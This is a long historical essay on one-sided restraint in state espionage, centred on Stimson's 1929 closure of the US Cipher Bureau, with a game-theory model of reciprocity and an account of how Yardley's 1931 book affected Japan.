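# One-sided restraint in spying, from the 1929 closure of the Black Chamber to PPD-28

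## What one-sided restraint in spying means and how to judge it

States spy on rivals and allies alike, and they almost never agree to stop. Occasionally a government limits its own spying without asking for a promise in return. Many of the best-known cases are American. In 1929 Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed the Cipher Bureau, the government codebreaking office later known to the public as the Black Chamber. President Jimmy Carter suspended spy flights over Cuba in 1977. In January 2014 President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which set limits on US intelligence gathering, including for data about foreigners. Defenders hope that other governments will respond in kind, or will at least become easier to deal with, while critics expect rivals to take the advantage and give nothing in return.

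One-sided restraint is a state's decision to stop or limit some form of spying without a matching commitment from others. A rival reciprocates if it limits its own spying because the first state did, not for an unrelated reason such as balancing a budget. It exploits the restraint if it keeps spying, or spies more, and gains from the first state's decision. If it carries on as before and gains nothing from the restraint, it has ignored it.

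Much of the history concerns signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The US National Security Agency's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* lists foreign communications, radars and weapons systems as sources. Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, is the part of this work that recovers the content of enciphered or encoded messages without the key. A government can hold back by not intercepting messages or by not trying to read those it intercepts.

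### What the law leaves open

Limits on spying are mostly self-imposed because international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. Treaties on war deal with spies, but no treaty covers espionage in peacetime (Pereira and da Silva, 2025, *The Legality of International Espionage*). Scholars disagree about what follows from that gap. *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020) illustrates the disagreement with papers from a 1961 meeting of international lawyers, held the year after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Julius Stone thought that states lived in a system of "reciprocally tolerated espionage". Quincy Wright regarded spying as illegal intervention in another state's affairs, and Richard Falk doubted that the debate over legality was useful.

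More recent work tends to judge the method. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out might. Under this view, an agent who slips into a country and plugs a USB drive full of spyware into its systems violates that country's sovereignty, while a satellite that collects from orbit does not. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn, finds no general prohibition on economic cyber espionage either. Lubin favors a stricter limit, arguing that states are free to spy for national security or international stability, though their targets have no duty to tolerate it, and that spying to advance corporate interests abuses this freedom.

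Custom, the other main source of international law, is unlikely to settle the matter soon. States make customary law by acting openly and accepting or rejecting one another's claims. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* explains that secret conduct cannot count toward it, because other states have no chance to respond. A spy still faces prison under the target country's own law, while the government that sent the spy faces protests and embarrassment but otherwise decides for itself how far to go.

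### Why a government holds back

What counts as success depends on why a government restrains its spying. A government that thinks a form of spying is wrong whatever others do needs no response from anyone. Stimson's maxim that trusting people makes them trustworthy only partly fits this motive, because it is also a prediction about how trusted people will behave. If a government wants to reassure the target, restraint works only when the target notices it and believes it.

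A government may also cut back its spying because it fears exposure. News of a spying program can anger allies and voters, and trimming the program limits the damage even if no adversary changes its behavior. PPD-28, for example, came after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance. Finally, a government may be short of money or may think the intelligence isn't worth its cost.

A government can have several of these motives at once. Bidgood, writing on arms control, observed that self-restraint would suit the military budget cuts she expected after the pandemic. Officials also have an incentive to give the noblest reason in public. A budget cut presented as a gesture of trust is a poor test of whether trust works, because the rival may well guess that the government gave up little.

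### The incentive to cheat

Suppose that two states choose, in each round, whether to spy on each other or refrain, and that their scores are as follows.

| | Other side refrains | Other side spies |
|---|---|---|
| **First side refrains** | 3 each | First side 1, other side 4 |
| **First side spies** | First side 4, other side 1 | 2 each |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, which gives each a score of 3, to mutual spying, which gives each 2. But spying raises a state's score from 3 to 4 if the other refrains and from 1 to 2 if the other spies, so in a single round both spy. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, researchers were testing it in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play such a game one hundred times in succession. A state that refrains alone gets 1, the lowest score in the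 table. *Spying for Peace* (Kapp 2007), a master's thesis on why states have never regulated peacetime espionage by treaty, lists this penalty for cooperating alone among the main reasons, along with the lack of any means of enforcement.

Restraint can be worthwhile when two sides face the same choice repeatedly. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a "grim strategy", under which each player cooperates until someone fails to, and then never cooperates again. In spying, a breach can go unnoticed, so let p be the chance that the victim detects it. Assume that there are no false alarms, and that a detected breach sends both sides back to spying for good. Let d be the weight of the next round relative to this one, so that if d is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now.

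A state that considers cheating gains 1 point at once, because it scores 4 instead of 3. With chance p it also loses 1 point in every later round, because it scores 2 instead of 3. A point lost in each later round is worth d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Restraint therefore pays when

p × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives pd ≥ 1 − d. Collecting the terms in d gives d(1 + p) ≥ 1, and so

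d ≥ 1/(1 + p).

A state that plans to cheat in every round until its victim catches it faces the same threshold. When detection is certain, p is 1 and d need only be 0.5, so restraint can last even between governments that care half as much about the next round as about this one. When the victim detects one breach in ten, d must be at least 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and when it detects one in a hundred, d must be at least about 0.99. A government that faces an election or fears a war may well care less about the future than this requires, and Kapp argues that the high stakes of espionage make governments care even less about it.

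The formula covers restraint that both sides already practice, so the decision to go first has to be judged separately. Against a rival that spies, a state that stops for one trial round drops from 2 points to 1. If the rival follows and the restraint lasts, the state gains 1 point in every later round. The trial is worth making when the chance that the rival follows is at least (1 − d)/d, or one in ten when d is about 0.91. A patient state can therefore benefit from trying even when the rival probably won't follow, provided that the state can resume spying after a round and the rival can see that something has changed.

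### How secrecy hurts twice

Secrecy hides breaches, which keeps p low, but it also hides restraint. Outsiders cannot tell whether a codebreaking office has stopped work, and a government that says it has could be lying. A rival that does not believe the announcement keeps spying, and the restrained state scores 1 point a round while the rival assumes that both sides are still spying. Some forms of spying are easier to check. A country with radar, for example, can tell whether reconnaissance flights have stopped.

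Giving up spying can also make it harder for a state to catch a rival breaking an agreement. Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, argues that states would be unlikely to risk security agreements if they could not monitor each other covertly, because inspections follow schedules and satellites cannot see inside buildings. He cites India, which hid its preparations for a nuclear test by working around the known orbits of satellites. By this logic, a state that stops all spying lowers its chance of detecting violations and makes cheating more attractive to its rival.

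The choice between spying and refraining is a simplification. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) presents a model in which each state has a case officer who decides how hard to spy and an executive who decides how to respond to foreign spies. Harder spying is more likely to be discovered. An executive who discovers it can end the game for both sides or let the spy continue to preserve good relations. States in the model tolerate spying below a tacit threshold, and do so more readily the more they gain from good relations. In practice, restraint may therefore mean spying less, or less riskily, and a government that says nothing about a breach may have noticed it and chosen to tolerate it.

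### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way for one side to take the first step in reversing the nuclear arms race. He argued in a talk on disarmament, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), that great powers respond to each other's moves, so the habit that drove the build-up might also drive a reduction. In his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

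Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints Osgood's ground rules. A state should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. The steps should be sincere, varied and hard for the opponent to predict. The state should persist for a considerable time even if the other side does not respond immediately, but take greater risks only as the other side reciprocates. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave security intact, yet large enough to convince the adversary that the change is real. In the payoff table's terms, Osgood asks for more than one trial round, and the state loses another point in each round without a response.

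The usual evidence for GRIT comes from June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Clinton St. Quarterly recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a stop to strategic bomber production five days later, and that the two sides agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed. It is doubtful that Kennedy was applying Osgood's theory. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood finds it listed in his papers, but one listed copy came from a member of the public, and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he himself had not heard of GRIT at the time. The Soviet response is better evidence than Kennedy's reading, but outsiders could check nuclear testing in a way they cannot check codebreaking. Baker notes that the United States monitored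 compliance with the treaty from seismic stations and aircraft outside Soviet territory.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz objected in *Unilateral Initiatives* that the strategy assumed a Soviet Union willing and able to follow, and that it underestimated how fixed national positions had become in the Cold War. Bidgood cites a later criticism by Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who proves reliable in small matters will stay reliable as the stakes and the temptation to cheat increase. Osgood seems to have seen the danger, since his 1980 version of the rules put much more weight on protecting the side that goes first. A government that announces it will stop some kind of spying also admits that it has been doing it, and may reveal to the target which codes to change.

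### When spying reassures

The argument so far depends on both sides being better off when neither spies, which many scholars dispute. States often fear each other because they do not know each other's capabilities or intentions, and spying can reveal them. Stone distinguished a "red-light" function of espionage, which warns of a surprise attack, from a "green-light" function, which helps a state prepare one, and he wanted to limit only the second. Baker argues that spying supports treaties and negotiations by letting governments check promises they could not otherwise trust. Kapp goes further and argues that formal limits on espionage would create distrust.

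The best statistical support concerns satellites. Early and Gartzke's *Spying from Space* (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that high-casualty disputes were significantly less likely when either state had reconnaissance satellites, and least likely when both did. Writing for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke point out that satellites are unusual because most espionage needs secrecy to succeed. The result may therefore not carry over to stolen codes. There is contrary evidence even for satellites. Aaron Bateman's archival research, summarized in the Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), places American reconnaissance satellites within a Pentagon strategy for gaining an edge over the Soviet Union. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas adds that good intelligence on Arab armies helped prompt Israel to launch the Six-Day War in 1967. It tentatively concludes that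 politics matters more than technique, so rivals on stable terms can tolerate spying that in a crisis would look like preparation for war.

If the reassurance view is right, the payoffs above are wrong. If mutual spying scores 2.5 instead of 2, a detected cheat loses only half a point in each later round. The threshold for d then rises to about 0.67 with certain detection and 0.95 when the victim detects one breach in ten. If mutual spying scores above 3, no value of d sustains restraint, because the threatened punishment, a return to mutual spying, leaves both sides better off than restraint did. Whether spying reassures probably depends on what the spies are after. Knowing where a rival's missiles are may calm both governments, but it is hard to see how stealing a company's designs reassures anyone.

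### Questions for each case

Neither the formula nor the theory of reassurance can settle the matter in general, so any judgment has to rely heavily on the historical record. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. Who was the target? A promise to an ally and a concession to an enemy carry different risks, and some restraint has no single target.
2. Could the target see the restraint? If it could not, its failure to respond tells us little about whether it would have reciprocated.
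3. What did the target do? It may have reciprocated, exploited the restraint or ignored it, and a change in its behavior counts as reciprocity only if the restraint brought it about.
4. What did restraint cost? The relevant loss is the intelligence that the state could not get in some other way, together with any skills and staff that it would later have to rebuild.
5. How did it end? A state may abandon restraint because the other side cheated, but also because a war began or a new government took office, and only the first of these is evidence of exploitation.

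## Why Stimson closed the Cipher Bureau in 1929

The Cipher Bureau grew out of the First World War. The US War Department had no codebreakers when the country entered the war in April 1917. That June it commissioned Herbert Yardley, a State Department code clerk who had tried to solve his own department's messages for amusement on night shifts, and gave him two civilian assistants. By November 1918 his unit, MI-8, had 151 people, most of them typists and stenographers, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an NSA biographical article. The unit examined suspicious messages for the armed services, the State and Justice Departments and the wartime censors.

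Yardley wanted to keep MI-8 going in peacetime. According to a 1919 proposal, which he probably wrote, the unit had read almost 11,000 messages in 579 code and cipher systems in eighteen months, and there was no cheaper way to learn what foreign governments were telling their diplomats. In May 1919 the State and War Departments agreed to jointly fund a permanent bureau. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes it as the first national intelligence agency in peacetime American history.

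That summer Yardley moved the bureau to a brownstone in New York. He later said the law barred the State Department from spending its special funds in Washington, and another time said Washington was full of spies. New York also had the offices of several international cable companies. The staff received cash from a secret payroll and had no civil service status. For cover, Yardley and a part-time colleague formed the Code Compiling Company, which sold real code books to businesses from an office in front of the secure rooms.

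The bureau had few intercepts of its own. Western Union, Postal Telegraph and possibly other companies supplied copies of foreign governments' telegrams under an arrangement with the State or War Department. Yardley's staff deciphered and translated them and sent the results to Army intelligence, which passed copies to the State Department. Most of this material was diplomatic, so the Army soon lost interest in paying for it. The figures below come mainly from *A Brief History of U.S. COMINT Activities* by William Friedman, the Army codebreaker who later took over the bureau's files.

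| | State Department | Army | Total | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for fiscal 1920 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 51 |
| Fiscal 1921 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | about 16 |
| 1929 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 | 6 |

The bureau may never have received the full $100,000. Friedman wrote that this sum covered the first year, but *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* lists monthly payments that never add up to more than $50,000 a year, and the Army's payments begin only in June 1921. Nobody can now check Yardley's spending, because his financial records were destroyed in 1950 for unexplained reasons. By either account, the State Department was the main funder, so a new secretary of state could close the bureau by withdrawing his department's share.

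### What the decrypts told American negotiators

Japan was the bureau's most important target. In July 1919 Yardley promised to solve the Japanese diplomatic code within a year or resign, although neither he nor anyone on his staff knew Japanese. He solved it within five months. With the help of a former missionary hired as a translator, the bureau produced its first translation from Japanese in February 1920.

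The solution proved useful the following year, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes invited the naval powers to a disarmament conference in Washington. Markle's (1985) master's thesis, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, compared the surviving decrypts with Hughes's decisions. In July 1921 the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, was pressing for a preliminary meeting in London, while Hughes wanted a single conference in Washington. Hughes worried that Britain and Japan, which were allies, were working together, but telegrams between Tokyo and its ambassadors showed that they weren't. The Japanese government was unsure what the agenda would be and disliked having to choose between London and Washington. Hughes held out for one conference, and by mid-August Curzon had given up on the London meeting.

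Hughes then learned the outline of Japan's opening position from a telegram of October 20. Japan might accept a smaller army and navy if it kept its "proper ratio" to the American and British fleets and if the situation in the Pacific stayed much as it was. Hughes also knew from leading senators that Congress would not pay for the larger fleet and the Pacific fortifications that the US Navy wanted. He could therefore offer to leave the Pacific as it was, giving up little, and concentrate on the ratio.

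Hughes opened the conference in November by proposing that the United States scrap thirty capital ships (the largest warships, such as battleships), Japan twenty-five and Britain twenty-three, and that nobody build new ones for ten years. His plan would have left the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6, or 5:5:3, in capital-ship tonnage. Japan's delegates wanted 10:7 against the United States.

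The bureau followed the Japanese side of the argument over the next two weeks:

- On November 16 the delegation cabled Tokyo a plan that included the 10:7 ratio. The demand had apparently started with the delegates in Washington, so it was unlikely to be a fixed part of Japan's defense policy.
- On November 19 Tokyo replied with three versions of a counterproposal, ranging from 10:7.5 to 10:7. Two days earlier the head of the delegation, Baron Kato, had told reporters that Japan needed 10:7, and then a few hours later that it needed slightly more than 60 percent.
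- On November 28 Tokyo sent telegram number 700. It told Kato to avoid a clash with Britain and America, and authorized him to accept 10:6 if they pressed him. The bureau had a translation by December 2.

Japan accepted the American ratio about a week later. Yardley compared the negotiation to stud poker in which one player has seen the other's hidden card. The final treaty also covered France and Italy, with a full ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 (Nedved 2023). Nedved adds that at about the same time the bureau found Japan flexible over Yap, a Pacific island where important undersea cables met.

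Yardley's comparison exaggerates the effect of the decrypts. Hughes had proposed 10:6 before the bureau read any of the telegrams about ratios. On November 27, a day before Tokyo sent number 700, he told the American ambassador in Japan that he would stand by his original proposal. The ambassador had already reported that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and would probably not support Kato if he took an extreme position. Markle concludes that the decrypts mostly confirmed decisions Hughes had already made. They also reached him between a day and two weeks after Tokyo or its diplomats sent the originals. NSA likewise calls their importance mixed, since some translations covered matters that newspapers had already reported.

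Still, confirmation had some value. A negotiator who feared that Japan might walk out could have settled for 10:6.5, but after December 2 Hughes had good reason to think he didn't need to. This was also the bureau's best case, since NSA's history finds no other negotiation or policy that the bureau's work unambiguously affected.

### A bureau in decline

The bureau never again had so large a part in American diplomacy. A smaller budget in 1924 forced Yardley to dismiss more than half of his staff, and the six people who remained, including Yardley, moved to an ordinary office building. Telegrams also became harder to get. Censorship laws had required telegraph companies to hand over messages in wartime, but the companies were increasingly reluctant to do so in peacetime. Friedman wrote in 1942, in *A Brief History of U.S. Cryptologic Operations 1917-1929*, that this source had practically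 "dried up" by 1929 because the companies were afraid. Radio interception yielded too little to replace it. Yardley later hinted that he had used "rather subtle methods" to get messages, presumably theft or bribery, but the surviving records do not confirm it.

Friedman wrote that by 1929 the bureau was sending out only occasional translations of a few Japanese and Mexican diplomatic messages. It did no research and trained nobody. Yardley took $7,500 of the $25,000 budget and spent much of his time on private business, including real estate and commercial codes.

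Friedman and Yardley were rivals who fell out for good in 1931, and *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* warns that Friedman's dislike of Yardley affected parts of his historical writing. The same article notes that the bureau also reported successes in the late 1920s against Chinese, Nicaraguan and Peruvian systems. Yardley, however, had good reason to exaggerate. He claimed that the bureau deciphered more than 45,000 telegrams between 1917 and 1929, a figure repeated in Smithsonian magazine's *The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber*, but too few records survive to check it. The evidence of cuts in money and staff doesn't depend on either man's opinion, and a bureau of six people with few telegrams to read could not have been producing much.

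### How the closure happened

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Stimson took office as his secretary of state on March 28. Officials kept the bureau's work from him for several weeks so that he could settle in. Early in May they put a few translations of Japanese telegrams on his desk. Friedman wrote that when Stimson learned where they came from, he called the activity highly unethical, said the State Department's part in it would end immediately, and ordered the department's money withdrawn.

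Army intelligence officers persuaded Stimson to slow down. They feared the consequences of suddenly putting six people with secret knowledge out of work, especially since their skills had no commercial use and their jobs carried no retirement benefits. The bureau stopped active work but kept its employees for about two months to put the files in order. At the end of June, each received three months' pay in advance. The bureau officially closed on October 31. Friedman went to New York that month to collect its records for the Army.

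Stimson made his decision in the spring of 1929, and the codebreaking ended by early summer. The stock market crash cannot have prompted either, since it came in late October, just before the official closing date.

### Principle, money or convenience

Stimson explained the closure in *On Active Service in Peace and War*, the 1948 memoir he wrote with McGeorge Bundy. The book presents the decision, which he never regretted, as an application of a rule he tried to follow in his personal life, that "the way to make men trustworthy is to trust them". As he remembered it, the nations of 1929 were all working for a lasting peace, and he owed their ambassadors the courtesy one gentleman owes another.

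A secret closure could not test this rule, because a foreign ambassador who didn't know that Americans were reading his telegrams could hardly notice when they stopped. The decision is easier to understand as a matter of personal honor, because someone who thinks it shameful to read other people's letters will stop whether or not those people ever find out.

Friedman had long been unsure whether Stimson was responsible. Yardley told him in 1941 that Hoover had ordered the closure, and Friedman thought then that there might be some truth in this. After reading the memoir, he asked Bundy about it through Bundy's brother William, a friend from the war. He put Bundy's letter in reply, with a short historical note he wrote in March 1951, in the files of the Armed Forces Security Agency (1951), NSA's predecessor. Friedman concluded that the memoir and the letter settled the matter, and he asked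 his colleagues to keep the correspondence from the public for some years.

Bundy wrote that Stimson had ordered the closure himself, perhaps after consulting Hoover, and had always been proud of it. Stimson remembered being shocked when Joseph Cotton, his under secretary, told him of the work, and said they had agreed at once that it must stop. This account doesn't quite match Friedman's story of translations left on a desk. Bundy doubted that Stimson's diary could settle the details, because Stimson was not yet keeping one every day.

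The letter also records that Bundy argued with Stimson about the decision more than once. Stimson had strongly supported breaking Japanese codes as secretary of war from 1940, and Bundy pointed out that the United States was technically still at peace that year. Stimson insisted that war and peace called for entirely different conduct. By 1946 he seems to have conceded, reluctantly, that a government might have to do such work even in peacetime, but he held that the State Department should not do it. If this was also his view in 1929, he was protecting the good faith of diplomats, not asking the whole government to give up codebreaking. He may equally have adopted the distinction later, to reconcile his 1929 decision with what he did in the war.

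The memoir and the letter are not independent evidence, since both rest on Stimson's memory of events almost two decades earlier. But older evidence also supports the moral explanation. Yardley blamed Stimson's scruples in his 1931 book, before he came to blame Hoover, and Friedman's 1942 history reports them too. In the early 1930s, the Army's codebreakers showed their solutions to the chief signal officer but hid them even from Army intelligence, because they feared that another order from above would end their "unethical" work. If they had thought Stimson was only saving money, they would have had less reason to hide results the Army had already paid for.

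NSA's 2021 history nevertheless says the decision was "likely" based on the budget, though it cites no document from 1929 in support. NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection* page refers more vaguely to changing government priorities and policies. The budget explanation is somewhat plausible, because funding had long been declining and the bureau had little to show for the State Department's money. But the department's share was only $15,000 a year, or twice Yardley's salary, and no account of the May episode has Stimson asking about the cost. The budget explains why the bureau was so weak by 1929 and so easy to close, but not why Stimson acted within weeks of taking office.

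Before Stimson took office, the Army was already considering moving its codebreaking from Army intelligence to the Signal Corps, which compiled the Army's codes. The first known letter about the move is dated March 18, 1929, ten days before he started. The secretary of war approved the move on April 4, and it entered Army regulations on May 10. Major O. S. Albright argued for it on the grounds that the bureau's translations mainly served the State Department. The Army needed an office that did research and trained people for the next war, and Yardley's aging staff in New York wasn't doing that work.

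This reorganization would probably have ended Yardley's bureau in its existing form. Signal Corps officers wanted to rebuild from the bottom up, and they offered Yardley a temporary job at a salary they expected him to refuse. But the reorganization would not necessarily have ended American codebreaking against foreign diplomats. The new regulation gave the Signal Corps the task of solving enemy codes "in time of war", and the State Department could have kept paying someone to read diplomatic telegrams in peacetime, but Stimson's decision ended that funding. The Army's plan also left Yardley's bureau without a military patron who wanted to save it.

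Hoover gave a fourth account in a letter of July 12, 1954 to Colonel Truman Smith, a military intelligence historian. NSA's *Herbert Hoover, the Black Chamber, and Food* prints the passage. Hoover recalled that a code clerk had, "to aggrandize himself", publicized or leaked his work on telegrams to and from the foreign legations in Washington. Stimson then told Hoover that he had to denounce and stop the practice to preserve his relations with the embassies. Hoover said he had taken no part in the matter.

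If Hoover was right, Stimson acted to contain a scandal. But no other account mentions a leak in the spring of 1929. The details resemble what happened two years later, when Yardley, a former code clerk, published his story and the State Department denied knowing anything about him. Hoover wrote 25 years after the closure and may well have combined the two events. His denial of any role is more credible because it agrees with Bundy's letter. The evidence that he played a part is weak. Yardley's source was an unnamed woman correspondent who had supposedly heard it from the president. Thomas Dewey, the Republican presidential candidate and a friend of Yardley's, later claimed that Stimson had admitted acting on Hoover's orders.

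Principle is therefore the best explanation for Stimson's decision, although the bureau's condition made the principle easy to follow, since he gave up only a few translations and a small sum of money. Nobody knows whether he would have closed the bureau in December 1921, when he would have been receiving the telegrams about the naval ratio.

### When Stimson said it

In popular accounts, Stimson usually announces in 1929 that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. NSA's 2021 history also places the remark at the closure, with slightly different wording. According to AZ Quotes, a collection of quotations, the sentence's earliest known appearance in print is in Stimson's 1948 memoir. The memoir introduces the line as something Stimson "later said".

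According to the same entry, Louis Kruh concluded in an April 1988 article in *Cryptologia* that the words accurately represented Stimson's feelings in 1929. Kruh treated whether Stimson spoke them then as a separate question. Bundy's letter confirms that Stimson was fond of the phrase and kept returning to it when they argued about the closure. The phrase is therefore good evidence of how he defended the decision in the 1940s. In Friedman's account of the scene in May 1929, Stimson calls the work unethical but doesn't mention gentlemen or mail.

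### What the closure left running

Stimson's order ended only the State Department's funding. Friedman emphasized in his 1951 note that Army codebreaking survived on whatever the War Department could provide. This was very little at first. What remained of the Army's $10,000 contribution went to the Signal Corps, where Friedman and one clerk began what became the Signal Intelligence Service.

The Navy's codebreakers kept working without interruption when the Cipher Bureau closed. Safford (1952), in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States*, traces their office to 1924, when the Navy set up a "Research Desk" with one officer and four civilians. A few years earlier, agents had opened a safe in the Japanese consulate in New York and photographed a Japanese naval code. Japan's navy used that code until December 1930, so American naval officers were reading its messages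 before and after the closure.

The Navy had also been working on Japanese diplomatic codes since 1924, at first mainly to train its staff. It did so without help from the Army, which refused even to admit that Yardley's bureau existed. Safford writes that after the closure the Navy was for a time the only American source of decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, and that it tried to translate as many as it could. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* states instead that the closure left the United States unable to break foreign diplomatic codes at all. Safford, a retired Navy captain, had some interest in his service's reputation, but his account is more detailed on this point. The country had lost its main civilian codebreaking office, and the State Department had stopped paying for decrypts, but the American government was still reading Japanese diplomatic messages.

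Stimson also did not tell anyone abroad that he had closed the bureau. An announcement would have meant admitting that the United States had read the telegrams of delegations it had invited to Washington, and those of several friendly governments. He did not ask any other state to close its own codebreaking office. The public learned of both the bureau and its closure from the book Yardley published in 1931.

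## What other states did after 1929, and how the United States resumed codebreaking

There is no evidence that any government cut back its codebreaking because Stimson had closed the Cipher Bureau. This is unsurprising for the first two years, because he kept the closure secret. Foreign codebreakers continued their work, and by the early 1940s several countries were reading American diplomatic messages.

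### Who read American diplomatic codes

Friedman wrote in 1942 that British codebreakers had started work in 1914 and had not stopped for even a month since. A peacetime staff of no more than about 40 could keep up with the diplomatic messages of most governments that interested Britain. Britain also had access to the cables. In a magazine article, Yardley reprinted testimony about British supervision of cable traffic by Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union. When his questioner asked whether the messages that went to the British navy included government messages, Carlton asked to be excused from answering.

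In February 1942, Winston Churchill wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that British experts had worked out some of the cipher tables American diplomats used, and that he had ordered them to stop when the two countries became allies. Britain therefore stopped because of a wartime alliance, twelve years after Stimson's decision.

The State Department was an easy target. It encoded routine messages with the Gray and Brown codebooks, which replaced words and phrases with code groups, and did not encipher the result. For more sensitive messages, it had a strip cipher and codebooks such as A1, whose code groups clerks then enciphered. To use the strip cipher, a clerk slid paper strips with scrambled alphabets until the message appeared in one column, then sent the letters in another column.

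Two articles on a blog about wartime intelligence, *US diplomatic codes* (2012) and *The State Department's strip cipher* (2013), identify the countries that solved these systems.

| System | In use | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Gray codebook | From June 1918 | Germany, which read it throughout the war |
| Brown codebook | From 1938 | Germany, which read it throughout the war |
| A1 enciphered codebook | By 1941 | Germany, which recovered about 80 percent before Japan helped |
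| Strip cipher | 1930s to late 1944 | Japan, Germany, Finland, Hungary and probably Italy |

Three German agencies attacked the codebooks, often duplicating each other's work. Japan seems to have gained most from the messages of the American embassy in Chungking, China's wartime capital. Most of the detailed evidence concerns 1940 to 1944, and *The State Department's strip cipher* warns that this evidence is limited and not always reliable. It is less clear how much these countries read in the early 1930s.

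None of these successes depended on the closure. The Gray code was already almost eleven years old when Stimson took office, and Yardley, as a young clerk, had given his superiors a 100-page memorandum on how to solve the State Department's codes. Friedman suggested an indirect connection, arguing that breaking codes teaches a government how to improve its own, and that a government that doesn't break them may never suspect that others are reading its messages. But the State Department kept the Gray code in service throughout the ten years it paid for the Cipher Bureau. Foreign governments ignored Stimson's restraint, but they gained from poor American codes and would have done so even if the bureau had stayed open.

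Probably none of them knew of the closure before 1931. According to a 1967 memorandum for the deputy director of central intelligence, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, Yardley told the Japanese embassy in Washington in June 1930 that Americans had broken Japan's codes, and sold it this information and his methods for $7,000. In *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (2023), the NSA historian Nedved finds no solid evidence that Yardley willfully gave Japan intelligence. The quoted passage doesn't mention the closure, and if Yardley did make the sale, a Japanese official who believed him would have had more reason to change codes than to feel reassured.

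### Yardley's book

Out of work as the Depression began, Yardley went home to Indiana and wrote *The American Black Chamber*, which came out on June 1, 1931. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* reports that he told Friedman he published the book because his family needed the money, and told an old colleague that the government had treated him so badly that he had no qualms about revealing its secrets.

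He also argued that an American refusal to break codes was unlikely to persuade other countries to follow, and that the public ought to know the country was at a disadvantage. Since the government had given up codebreaking, he reasoned, an account of it could do no harm. He was right that other countries would not follow, but he was wrong that the government had given up codebreaking, since the Navy had never stopped.

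Yardley had understood the danger of disclosure in May 1920, when he warned in a letter that if the Japanese learned Americans could read their messages, they might change their codes so drastically that nobody could ever read them again. In 1931 he declined to show his manuscript to Army intelligence. His resignation from the Army Reserve took effect a day before the *Saturday Evening Post* printed the first excerpt, and he later said he had resigned to avoid a court-martial. Money was his most likely motive for publishing, as Nedved also concludes, and his grievance made it easier to act on. His five former employees had lost their jobs in the same way but kept quiet.

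The book caused an uproar in Japan. Friedman wrote that about 30,000 copies of the translation sold in Tokyo in less than a month, and suspected that the Japanese government had subsidized it. Two major newspapers serialized it, and headlines accused the United States of treachery at the Washington conference. Much of the anger fell on Baron Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington during the conference and was now foreign minister. Critics blamed him for failing to change the diplomatic code and used the charge to attack the whole cabinet. Shidehara was a liberal who favored good relations with the United States, so the book hurt one of the Japanese politicians most likely to welcome a gesture of trust.

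The American government did not present the closure as such a gesture. The State Department said that it knew nothing of Yardley's work and that Stimson had never heard of the bureau. The War Department said only that the bureau had not operated in the last four years, although it had closed less than two years before. Japan thus learned from one book that Americans had read its telegrams and had since stopped, while the American government denied most of the story.

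### Whether the book improved Japan's ciphers

Friedman held Yardley responsible for much of the difficulty that American codebreakers faced in 1942. He believed Yardley's book had ended the "blissful ignorance" of Japan's cipher experts and pushed them toward far more complex methods. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* supports him with evidence that the communications department of the Japanese Foreign Ministry asked to buy 138 copies of it in August 1931 to warn its embassies and legations. The ministry soon began to replace its hand ciphers with a machine.

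That machine, however, was based on earlier ones. According to an NSA article, the Swedish manufacturer Boris Hagelin sold Japan some obsolete cipher machines, which Japanese engineers took apart and used as the basis for their own. They named the result after the Japanese year corresponding to 1931, and it led to the diplomatic machine that Americans called Red. The engineers could hardly have begun all this work after reading a book published in June 1931.

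The naval evidence also fits an earlier change. In October 1931 the US Navy reported that a foreign navy had completely changed its systems and that reconstructing them would take at least two years. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* attributes the change to new cipher machines and ultimately to the book. But Safford dates the replacement of the old Japanese naval code to December 1, 1930, and *Cryptologic Challenge*, a history of cooperation between the American services, dates it to February 1931. Both dates precede the first magazine excerpt. If Yardley did sell secrets in June 1930, the sale could have prompted the new code, but the old one had been in use since 1918 and was due for replacement anyway.

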